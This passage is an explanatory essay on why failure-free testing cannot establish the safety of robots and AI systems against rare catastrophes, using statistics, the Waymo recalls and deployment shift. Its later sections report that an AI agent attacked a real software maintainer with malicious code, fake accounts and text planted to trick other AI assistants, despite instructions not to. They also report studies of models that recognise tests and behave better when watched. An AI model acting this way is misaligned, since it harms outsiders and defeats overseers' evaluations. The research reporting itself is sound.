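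A robot that behaves well in thousands of situations will not necessarily behave well in those between them. That inference assumes its behaviour varies smoothly, and Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) show in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that a finite sample cannot certify smoothness without further assumptions. The same scattered points could come from a smooth curve with noise around it or from a jagged curve with almost no noise, so an interval that is valid in both cases has to be wide enough for the jagged one. Physics may give good reasons to expect a robot's braking distance to change smoothly with its load, but there is much less reason to expect this of a neural network's response to a camera image.

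The difficult cases can also arise in practice. Hammouda and colleagues give the example of an insurer whose portfolio includes extremely rare catastrophic claims. Most samples of its claims would look well behaved, but the catastrophic claims they miss could decide whether the insurer makes a loss. Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning to make a small language model comply when the prompt explicitly signalled a test and behave differently when the signal was only implicit. This proves that such systems can exist, but it doesn't show how often they arise by accident, because Santos-Grueiro built the model for this purpose.

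Similar test results can conceal real differences in safety even in systems that nobody designed to mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes error-prone models whose benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable ones. It also cites a medical study of more than 300,000 interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in real use. These failures were common enough for researchers to find once the models were in use, so they provide little evidence about events as rare as one in a million.

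Assumptions about the world can also make a method workable where an impossibility result would otherwise rule it out. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can consult a mentor while it learns. They prove that, in general, any algorithm must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. However, if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in a standard sense, they give an algorithm that asks less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's. The agent could not learn from its own catastrophe-free record whether the mentor's policy belongs to such a class.

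## Why repairing the observed failures leaves the unobserved ones

The calculations so far treated the episodes as tests of a fixed policy, but during training the episodes also change the robot's policy. When the robot clips a rack, the cost signal makes the actions that led to the collision less likely, and after enough repetitions the robot stops clipping racks. Training therefore removes the failures that occur and leaves the others in place.

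The simplest learning algorithms make this explicit. After $n$ episodes they move the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(R(\tau_i)-\lambda C(\tau_i)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i) ,$$

where $\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the actions in episode $i$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ points toward parameters that make those actions more likely. Each episode adds one term, and a costly episode pushes its own actions down. A catastrophe that never occurred adds no term, whatever it would have cost.

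The failures that survive training are mostly those too rare to have occurred and those the cost signal missed. Logs contain fewer failures as training goes on, partly because the policy is safer and partly because the remaining failures are the kind that logs don't contain. Engineers can deliberately search for more failures and train on those too, but this removes only the failures they find.

### Ten faults or a thousand

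Suppose two robots each fail once in 1,000 episodes. The first has 10 failure modes with a probability of $10^{-4}$ each, and the second has 1,000 modes with a probability of $10^{-6}$ each. Engineers run each robot for 100,000 episodes and then repair every failure mode they have seen. Assume each repair works and affects nothing else.

A mode with probability $p_j$ stays out of the log with probability $(1-p_j)^n$, so the average failure probability left after the repairs is

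$$\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^n .$$

| | 10 modes at $10^{-4}$ | 1,000 modes at $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in the log | about 100 | about 100 |
| Different modes seen | 10 | about 95 |
| Modes seen exactly once | almost always 0 | about 90 |
| Failure probability after repair | $5 \times 10^{-8}$ | $9 \times 10^{-4}$ |

The first robot's figure is an average over many possible logs. Usually no failure modes remain after repair, but in about one in 2,200 such campaigns, a mode with a probability of $10^{-4}$ goes unobserved and so isn't repaired. The second robot still has about 905 of its failure modes and more than nine-tenths of its risk after repair.

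If the engineers replay the same 100,000 episodes after the repairs, neither robot fails. In 100,000 new episodes, the first robot would almost certainly still have no failures, while the second would fail about 90 times.

The assumption that repairs affect nothing else is probably too pessimistic about learning systems. A robot that learns to give one kind of shelf more room may give every shelf more room, in which case one repair removes many failure modes. But changing the policy can also create a new failure mode, and the old log won't help find it.

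### Counting the failures seen once

The two logs contain the same number of failures, but only the second is full of modes that appeared once. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published an estimate based on such counts and credited it to Alan Turing. If $m_1$ modes appear exactly once in $n$ episodes, the Good–Turing estimate is

$$\hat U = \frac{m_1}{n} .$$

The fraction $m_1/n$ estimates the missing mass, the total probability of all the modes that have not yet appeared. If we set one episode aside, it shows a failure mode that the other $n-1$ episodes lack exactly when that mode occurs once in the whole log. The fraction of episodes for which this happens is $m_1/n$, which on average equals the missing mass after $n-1$ episodes. For the second robot, the estimated remaining risk is about $90/100{,}000 = 9 \times 10^{-4}$. For the first robot, the estimate is almost always zero.

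Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species a survey has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzers, which test software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The estimates had reasonably low bias in trials on six open-source programs, totaling 8.2 months of fuzzing, even though earlier inputs influenced later ones.

The result describes the inputs a fuzzer generates, which may have little to do with what users do. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) therefore proposes counting how many users meet each defect during a trial release. The paper's upper bound holds only on average. In its simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 25 encounters, the estimate fell below the true value in 47% of samples.

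The estimate is also unreliable if the engineers repair each mode as soon as it appears, because then no mode can appear twice. The first robot's log would contain ten modes seen once each, and the estimate would be $10^{-4}$, about 2,000 times too high. A training log has much the same problem, because training repairs failures as it goes. The engineers need a stretch of episodes in which the policy stays fixed and failures can recur.

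If the log contains no failures, $m_1$ is zero and so is the estimate. Suppose the warehouse robot has a single catastrophic mode with a probability of one in a million. About nine logs in ten will then contain no failures, and the estimate will be zero when it should be $10^{-6}$. In most of the others, the mode will appear once, and the estimate will be $10^{-5}$ although no unseen mode remains. The estimate is right on average but wrong in more than 99% of logs.

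Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no other estimator can guarantee a small percentage error for every distribution. Their proof is another two-world argument, using pairs of distributions that can produce the same sample although the missing mass is 40% larger in one than in the other. Good–Turing works well when there are very many rare outcomes, but can fail when probabilities drop quickly, for instance when each outcome is half as likely as the one before. The second robot's remaining danger after repair is therefore greater but easier to estimate.

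Even a perfect estimate of the missing mass would cover only the conditions that produced the log. An estimate from night episodes leaves out failure modes that need a person in the aisle. The estimate also doesn't measure cost, as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge, so a crash on the sign-in screen counts the same as a cosmetic glitch. If the second robot's 905 remaining modes all scuff boxes at a cost of 10, they add about 0.009 to the average cost of an episode. If just one of them brings down a rack instead, that mode alone adds 1, but the Good–Turing estimate doesn't change.

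### Heavy tails on the road

Philip Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, used a similar contrast to question whether road testing and repair can make driverless cars safe. Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once in a million miles on average. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, a billion miles of testing will reveal each kind about ten times. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the same testing will reveal only 1% of them. Fixing those would raise the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

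Koopman calls the second case a heavy tail, meaning that a great many failure modes are each too rare to expect in testing but together are too likely to ignore. The term doesn't refer here to how much harm each failure does. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) concludes that finding enough of the unknown hazards may be too expensive, even when all the evidence about known hazards looks good.

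Rare cases can involve only ordinary things. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. A car should stop and then go in the first case, but in the second it should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign. A training set can contain plenty of people, poles and stop signs and still lack this combination. The number of such combinations is practically unlimited, so Koopman asks only whether developers can catch enough of them to make the remaining risk acceptable.

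Koopman also warns that training on a known failure may not fix it. After a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus, the company updated its software on 17 November 2025. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers in such situations. But School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reported that violations in Austin continued after the update and a December recall. By mid-January the school district had counted a total of 24 violations.

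Other failures have since come to light. CBS News reported a recall after some cars drove past ramp-closure signs (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). At the end of November 2026, Rivers described two more recalls, covering all 4,488 vehicles (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Some cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

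A heavy tail would produce a history like this, but so would a smaller number of faults that were imperfectly repaired. The recalls don't show which explanation is right, and Koopman's own slides have a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". Waymo's low rate of serious crashes also suggests that a car can have many rare faults and still be no more dangerous than a human driver.

### How slowly repair works

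The evidence of a heavy tail is better for conventional software. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software reliability*, Brady, Anderson and Ball cite the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems, which showed that the chance of failure on the $t$-th test falls roughly as $k/t$ for some constant $k$, so halving the failure rate requires doubling the number of tests.

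Any single bug disappears faster than that, because its chance of remaining undetected after $n$ tests falls exponentially with $n$. The slow decline comes from having many bugs with very different probabilities. After $n$ tests, a bug with probability $p$ contributes $p(1-p)^n$ to the average remaining risk. This contribution peaks at about $0.37/n$ when $p$ is about $1/n$, where the bug is common enough to matter but rare enough to have been missed. $N$ bugs together therefore contribute at most $0.37N/n$, but this bound can't be calculated because $N$ is unknown.

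Brady and colleagues show that debugging removes only as many bugs as it must for the program to pass its tests. A change in how people use the program can later trigger the bugs that remain. They find nearly the same mathematics in natural selection, where this minimal removal helps a species by preserving genetic variety.

Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to make a program safe enough for an aircraft by repairing its bugs. They used data from an earlier experiment in which researchers removed bugs from a program called A1 one at a time. The program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. On a line fitted to the logarithms of the data, each repair cuts the probability to about a quarter. If the probability of failure during a ten-hour mission is limited to $10^{-9}$, a program that receives ten inputs a second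 can have a failure probability of only $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ per input. According to the fitted line, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that limit. The last bug would appear about once in $10^{14}$ inputs, so finding it alone would take about 340,000 years of testing in real time. For five other programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

These figures assume that a pattern seen in a few repairs continues far beyond them, and there is little reason to trust it that far. Miller (1988), in *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability*, compared two models with one record of bug discoveries. In the first, new bugs kept appearing at a constant rate, as if the repairs had made no difference, and in the second the rate declined. Both fitted the first 100 units of testing about equally well, but over the next 100 the first predicted 50 new bugs and the second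 about 27. Miller had generated the data from the constant-rate model.

### Selecting the lucky policy

Training several policies and deploying the one with the best record creates another problem. Suppose the warehouse company has a safe policy that never causes a catastrophe and a riskier one that takes tighter turns around the racks. The riskier policy earns 1 more per episode, but it has a one-in-100,000 chance per episode of a catastrophe that loses 1,000,000. Its expected loss from catastrophes is $10^{-5} \times 10^{6} = 10$ per episode, so it is worse than the safe policy by 9 per episode.

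Each policy now runs for 100,000 episodes. The risky one has a clean record with probability

$$(1-10^{-5})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.37 ,$$

and then looks better than the safe policy by 1 per episode. If it causes even one catastrophe, its average cost rises by 10 and the company rejects it. The company therefore chooses the risky policy only when the record contains no sign of the risk. Over 10 million episodes of deployment, that choice would lead to about 100 catastrophes.

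Testing more candidates makes a bad choice more likely. If the company independently tests ten such risky policies alongside the safe one, there is a 99% chance that at least one risky policy will have a clean record, and the company will almost never choose the safe one.

Selection also undermines the rule of three, whose 95% confidence applies to a policy chosen before the test. Suppose 100 candidates each have a catastrophe probability of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, well above the bound of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ that a clean record would give. Each has less than a 1% chance of a clean record, but the chance that at least one of them has a clean record is about even. Allowing for 100 candidates raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $7.6/n$. The company could instead run the winner for another 100,000 episodes and judge it on those alone. This removes the effect of selection, but the risky policy would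 still pass 37% of the time.

A learning algorithm makes many such choices in a single run, each time moving to a policy that scores slightly better. If tighter turns earn more reward, it will keep tightening them until failures start to appear. Training can then end with a policy whose catastrophes are just too rare to have shown up in the training episodes.

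## How deployment comes to differ from training

A catastrophe too rare to appear in training can become common in deployment if its causes become common. The warehouse robot's move from night shifts to day shifts is a simple example. The standard statistical correction for such differences shows where training data stop being useful.

### Reweighting the training data

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of situation $x$ in training, $q(x)$ its probability in deployment, and $c(x)$ the average cost when it arises. If the company knows both probabilities, it can multiply each training cost by the weight $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, so that situations more common by day count for more:

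$$\mathbb{E}_q[C] = \sum_x q(x)\,c(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,c(x) = \mathbb{E}_p[wC] .$$

For the unsafe robot in the two-world proof, a person steps into the aisle in one night episode in a million and in 1% of day episodes, so each night episode with this event gets a weight of 10,000. Most logs of 100,000 night episodes contain no such event, and the reweighted estimate of the loss is then zero. If the event occurs once, the estimate is 100,000 per episode, ten times the true value. The 100,000 night episodes estimate the daytime loss about as precisely as ten day episodes would.

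*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes error bounds for reweighted classifiers that depend on the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart the training distribution $p$ and the deployment distribution $q$ are. One version of it is the logarithm of $\sum_x q(x)^2/p(x)$, which becomes infinite if any situation that occurs in deployment has zero probability in training. The weight for that situation is undefined because computing it would mean dividing by zero.

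The deployment cost therefore has to be split. Let $U$ be the set of situations outside the training support. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[C] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_p[wC]}_{\text{covered}} + \underbrace{q(U)\,\mathbb{E}_q[C \mid U]}_{\text{uncovered}} .$$

The training data contain no information about the average cost inside $U$. If costs run from 0 to $C_{\max}$, the second term can be anything from 0 to $q(U)\,C_{\max}$. For example, if nobody ever enters the aisle at night, the uncovered part of the day shift could add anywhere between 0 and 10,000 per episode.

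The company can still learn $q(U)$ without running the robot, by counting how often people cross the aisles. It can also reduce $q(U)$ by building a barrier. If the barrier cut crossings to one episode in a million, the uncovered term would be at most 1 per episode, however the robot behaved around people. But the company can do either only if someone has thought of people crossing the aisles.

### A bound with a missing term

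The best-known theoretical treatment of deployment shift comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns classifiers, such as a detector that decides whether a camera image contains a person. Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ be the error rate of classifier $h$ on the source distribution (here, night images) and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ its error rate on the target distribution (day images). For any $h$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$ of possible classifiers,

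$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + D + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\big] .$$

The company can estimate $\varepsilon_S(h)$ from labelled night images. The middle term, $D$, is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, between how often the two disagree by night and how often they disagree by day. Estimating $D$ requires day images but no labels.

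The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest combined error that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ could achieve on both kinds of image. It contains $\varepsilon_T$, so the company cannot measure it without labelled day images. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) warns that $\lambda$, which researchers often assume is small, can grow when a network learns features that look alike in both domains. For example, a network could make night and day images look alike by discarding information about people. The middle term would shrink, but no classifier using those features could detect a person.

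*PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) gives a bound with a separate term for the uncovered region. This term is the worst feasible target error where the source data are uninformative. An earlier version, in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015), uses the probability that a deployment case falls outside the training support, which corresponds to $q(U)$ above. Including a term for the uncovered region does not make that term measurable. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* notes that quantifying how well one classifier could do on both distributions usually requires at least some labelled target data.

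### New situations and changed dynamics

An agent can fail in a new situation even if it has met the same danger many times. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, using a game on a five-by-five grid. The agent had to reach a goal, and stepping on a lava square counted as a catastrophe. Agents that performed perfectly on their training grids still walked into lava on new ones. Standard agents did so even after training on 1,000 grids. The new grids came from the same distribution as the old ones, so the failures happened without a formal distribution shift.

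Averaging the action values of nine independently trained networks (an ensemble) significantly reduced these catastrophes. So did adding a classifier that learned from catastrophes in training and blocked actions it classified as dangerous. With more than 100 training grids, the classifier also lowered the share of grids that agents solved, possibly because it was too cautious.

Ensembles of five agents brought no significant improvement in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent jumps over lava to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues suspected that this was because more time passes between the mistake and the catastrophe. On the grid, a wrong move puts the agent in lava immediately, but a CoinRun agent jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, unable to change course in mid-air.

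The ensemble could still serve as an alarm, since after training on only ten levels, disagreement among the five agents' estimates of future reward helped to predict a catastrophe one step ahead. It helped less at ten steps ahead, or after training on more levels. A warning that arrives when the agent is already in mid-air is useful only if somebody else can intervene. All these agents had also fallen into lava during training, whereas the warehouse company has no catastrophes in its record, so it couldn't train a blocker this way.

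The situations can also stay the same while their consequences change. Suppose the robot travels at 2 metres per second and starts braking 1.5 metres from a person. If it decelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it needs $v^2/2a = 1$ metre to stop. If a film of oil halves its deceleration, it needs 2 metres and hits the person. The camera image may be identical with and without the oil, so $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are equal and every weight is 1, but $c(x)$ is different. Reweighting therefore fails even with complete coverage. A similar change, in the correct label for the same image, enters the Ben-David bound through $\lambda$.

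### Many copies failing together

On 20 December 2025 a power outage knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the streets. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 customers at its peak and that videos showed several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights on.

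According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such signals on the day of the outage. Sometimes, though, a car requests confirmation before it proceeds. This procedure had worked in smaller outages, but this one caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for replies added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that cellular networks also failed, so lost connections may have contributed.

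Testing one car at a time would miss this, as a simple queue shows. Suppose remote staff can answer 50 requests a minute and the fleet normally sends 10, so every car gets a quick reply. If an outage raises the rate to 80 a minute, the backlog grows by 30 a minute, and after 20 minutes a new request has to wait 12 minutes. The designers planned for the situation each car is in, but not for so many cars needing help at once.

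The stalled cars also got in one another's way. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator treats each vehicle as independent. The outage caused gridlock but no known catastrophe. Axios raised the prospect of hundreds of cars freezing during an earthquake or fire. Waymo responded to the outage by sending its whole fleet information about regional outages so that cars could proceed more decisively.

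Shared causes also weaken the rule of three. If 1,000 robots work for 100 days without a failure, the record contains 100,000 robot-days. If failures were independent, the rule would put each robot's daily failure probability below $3 \times 10^{-5}$. But if a single condition could make all 1,000 robots fail on the same day, the record contains only 100 trials of that condition, and the upper bound on its probability is about 3% per day.

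### People who adapt or attack

People change their behaviour once they know how a system behaves. If warehouse workers learn that the robot always stops, they may start stepping in front of it to save time. If crossings rise from 1% of episodes to 5%, a braking fault that appears only at crossings would cause five times as much harm, even though the robot hasn't changed.

An attacker can produce a much larger shift. Suppose a certain pattern on a box makes the robot swerve into a rack, and the pattern turns up by chance in one episode in a million. With a loss of 1,000,000, the expected cost is 1 per episode. Somebody who discovers the pattern and tapes it to a shelf can raise that to 1,000,000. The original estimate was correct, but it described a world in which nobody was choosing the inputs. In the worst case, the relevant quantity changes from an average to a maximum:

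$$\sum_x q(x)\,c(x) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \max_x\, c(x) .$$

The company cannot calculate weights for this in advance, because the attacker chooses $q$ after seeing the robot. Robust training is meant to prepare the robot for a set of possible distributions, but someone still has to choose which distributions to include.

### Situations that the policy creates

A policy partly determines which situations it meets. Suppose the company's logs come from an old controller and it wants to predict the costs of a new policy. If the warehouse itself stays the same, its transition probabilities cancel, and the weight for an episode of $T$ steps is

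$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)} .$$

If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of 100 recorded actions, the episode's weight is $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000. Small differences at each step therefore make a few episodes dominate the estimate. If the old controller always kept to the middle of the aisle, the logs also contain no data on what happens when the new policy cuts close to the racks.

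A similar incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, in July 2026. It challenged several models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. UK AISI found that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of those 10, out of its 43 attempts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

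In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. It also planted text meant to trick other AI coding assistants, so for those assistants it was an attacker of the kind just described. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. The maintainer had no part in the challenge and became involved only through the model's own actions.

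Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the full technical report, examines whether better information would have stopped the model. The researchers restarted the task in simulation from edited summaries of the model's earlier work, adding evidence that the maintainer was real. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it kept attacking in every observed run, even with 16 additions. In 3 of 25 further runs, it attacked even though the summary also included an instruction not to.

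Kenton and colleagues found something similar in much less capable agents. Their CoinRun ensemble contained information about an approaching catastrophe, but averaging its members didn't prevent it. Mythos 5 could likewise identify the harm when asked about it, but didn't avoid it during a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have generalised better to direct questions than to long tasks, though they lacked the training information needed to test this.

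### Models that recognise a test

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs. The rate was 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and zero for Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model. The researchers could not tell how much of the drop came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test, because Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs and the newer Anthropic models did so far more often.

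A short calculation shows how recognition distorts a test result. Suppose a model takes a fraction $t$ of test episodes and a fraction $s$ of deployment episodes for tests. It misbehaves at rate $m_1$ when it thinks it is in a test and at rate $m_0$ when it doesn't. If nothing else differs, then

$$\text{test rate} - \text{deployment rate} = (t - s)(m_1 - m_0) .$$

If a model recognises every test and never misbehaves in one, then $t = 1$ and $m_1 = 0$, and its test record will be perfect however large $m_0$ is. Episodes that the model takes for real lie outside the support of the tests, even if the tasks are otherwise the same.

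Models can already tell tests from real use much of the time. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts as one or the other. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each closed-source family, the newest model scored highest. Models can develop this ability without being deliberately trained for it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found that during a part of OpenAI o3's capabilities training that included no alignment tasks, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%.

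The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and tentative experiment using a task that tempts models to cheat. When the prompt stated that the task was part of a behavioural benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

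OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct or incorrect. A test can therefore overstate danger as well as understate it, and the result alone isn't enough to tell which.

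One response is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, April 2026) reported a test setup that none of the models tried could reliably distinguish from deployment. Newer models may be better at telling the two apart. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that even checking a measure of test recognition requires deployment data, which the company would also need to measure $\lambda$.

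Another approach builds the test from deployment data. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* has a candidate model continue real conversations from a recent deployment, with identifying details removed. This should bring the test distribution much closer to actual use. But the conversations come from people using an earlier model, so they cannot include situations that arise only because the new model acts differently.

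## Unknown unknowns and the black-swan critique of risk statistics

An unknown unknown is a failure mode that nobody has identified, so nobody has estimated its probability, tested for it or built a barrier against it. Oil on the floor and a city-wide power outage don't qualify, because a careful engineer could have thought of them before deployment. Economists have argued for a century about what we can learn from statistics when the failure mode is unknown. The best-known critics hold that risk estimates are least reliable where the losses are largest.

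### Knight and Taleb

The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for cases where people know the distribution of outcomes, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to group with others and count. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can guess the chance of success, but has too few similar decisions to check the guess against.

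The boundary is gradual, because anyone can enlarge a group by accepting looser similarities. Even good statistics require a judgment from outside the data because, as Knight pointed out, confidence in past proportions rests on a prior belief that the remaining causes are random. The warehouse company can calculate proportions for the night shift from its log, but it can't use the log to establish that day shifts belong to the same group.

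Knight also mentioned events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error. Nassim Taleb, a former derivatives trader, popularized a similar idea as the "black swan". *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2023) quotes his definition of a black swan as an event that nothing in the past convincingly points to, that has an extreme impact, and that people afterwards explain as if it had been predictable.

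Taleb (2008), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, argued that rare events can dominate a total, yet samples contain the least information about them. In one portfolio exposed to British interest rates, a single day accounted for close to 99% of the variation over 20 years. For silver, sugar and several other price series, one day in 40 years supplied 70–90% of the kurtosis, a measure of extreme values based on fourth powers. If the data were normally distributed, the largest of 10,000 observations should supply only about 0.8% of the sum of fourth powers (Taleb, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, 2020).

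Taleb accepts ordinary statistics where no single case can matter much. For example, adding the heaviest person alive to a group of 1,000 barely changes the group's total weight. His "fourth quadrant" contains decisions that depend on the size of an outcome when a single outcome can outweigh all the others. Decisions based on the robot's CVaR or expected harm belong there. Its violation probability is the chance of a yes-or-no event, so the rule of three can bound it when conditions stay the same.

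### Small samples, wrong tails and missing outcomes

The critique covers three faults, and more data reliably fixes only one of them, a sample that is too small. The company can collect that data by running more episodes if it can afford them and the conditions are right.

Another fault is to assume the wrong shape for the tail. Suppose costs above some threshold follow a power law, so that the chance of exceeding the threshold $x$ times over is

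$$\Pr(X > x) = x^{-a} .$$

Among losses above the threshold, one in a billion is more than 1,000 times the threshold if the tail exponent $a$ is 3, and one in a million if $a$ is 2. Taleb estimated this exponent more than 40,000 times on samples of economic data and found a mean error above 1. Even a smaller error could change the expected loss beyond a given level more than tenfold. Additional ordinary cases improve the estimate only slowly, because the two distributions differ most where there are almost no data.

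The outcome can also be missing from the model's list of possible outcomes. A model that lists only scuffed boxes, late deliveries and fallen racks gives a battery fire a probability of zero, however well it fits the log. The company could add an "other" category, but it would still have to choose its probability and cost. The Good–Turing estimate can help with the probability if new kinds of failure keep appearing under the same conditions, but it can't estimate the cost.

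### What a prior adds to a clean record

Bayesian methods always give an answer, even when the log contains no failures. Statisticians call the analyst's starting belief about the failure rate the prior. A common choice is the Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, which act like $a$ imaginary failures and $b$ imaginary successes. After $k$ failures in $n$ episodes, the mean failure rate is

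$$\frac{a + k}{a + b + n} .$$

With no failures, $k$ is zero and the estimate is nearly $a/n$. Since $a$ comes entirely from the prior, three analysts with different priors can reach very different estimates from the same 100,000 failure-free episodes.

| Prior | Initial probability that the rate is below one in a million | Mean rate after the clean record | Expected catastrophes in 10 million episodes |
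|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.0001% | $10^{-5}$ | 100 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.06% | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 50 |
| Beta(0.01, 1) | 87% | $10^{-7}$ | 1 |

Statisticians often use either of the first two priors to represent ignorance, yet their means here differ by a factor of two. Before the robot ran, the last analyst was already fairly sure that it was safe. If the log had instead contained 100 catastrophes, all three means would have been close to one in 1,000 and within about 1% of one another. The choice of prior therefore matters little when the log contains many catastrophes, but it largely determines the estimate when there are none.

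### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The prior can matter even more when there is no limit on the loss. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) considers a society that doesn't know how far its future consumption might fall. Let $C$ be future consumption relative to today's, and suppose $y = \ln C$ follows a normal distribution with known mean $\mu$ and unknown spread $s$, which the analyst has to learn from $n$ observations.

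If the analyst knew $s$, extreme falls in consumption would be so improbable that they added little to the expected loss. Averaging over the possible values of $s$ instead gives a Student-t distribution:

$$f(y) \propto \left(1 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{n\nu}\right)^{-(n+k)/2} .$$

Here $\nu$ is the variance of the sample and $k$ describes the strength of the prior. The middle of this curve looks almost normal, but its tails shrink only as a power of $y$.

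Weitzman measures the stakes by the value of one extra unit of future consumption, which is proportional to $C^{-\eta} = e^{-\eta y}$, where $\eta$ measures aversion to risk. As $y$ falls, this value grows exponentially, while the probability shrinks only as a power of $|y|$. The value eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value is infinite for any finite $n$. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem and showed that it doesn't depend on starting from a normal distribution.

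A similar calculation for the robot shows where the infinity comes from. Suppose the logarithm of its cost looks normally distributed, with a sample spread of 1. With ten episodes and a standard prior, larger costs at first contribute less and less to the expected cost, but their contributions begin to grow again at about 22,000 times the typical cost. With 100,000 episodes, they don't begin to grow again until $e^{100{,}000}$ times the typical cost, a multiple with more than 43,000 digits and more than any warehouse could lose. The theorem is therefore more worrying when the record is short and the largest possible loss is very large, as Weitzman thought it was for the climate.

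William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem's assumptions make zero consumption infinitely bad. A society that accepted this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Real societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

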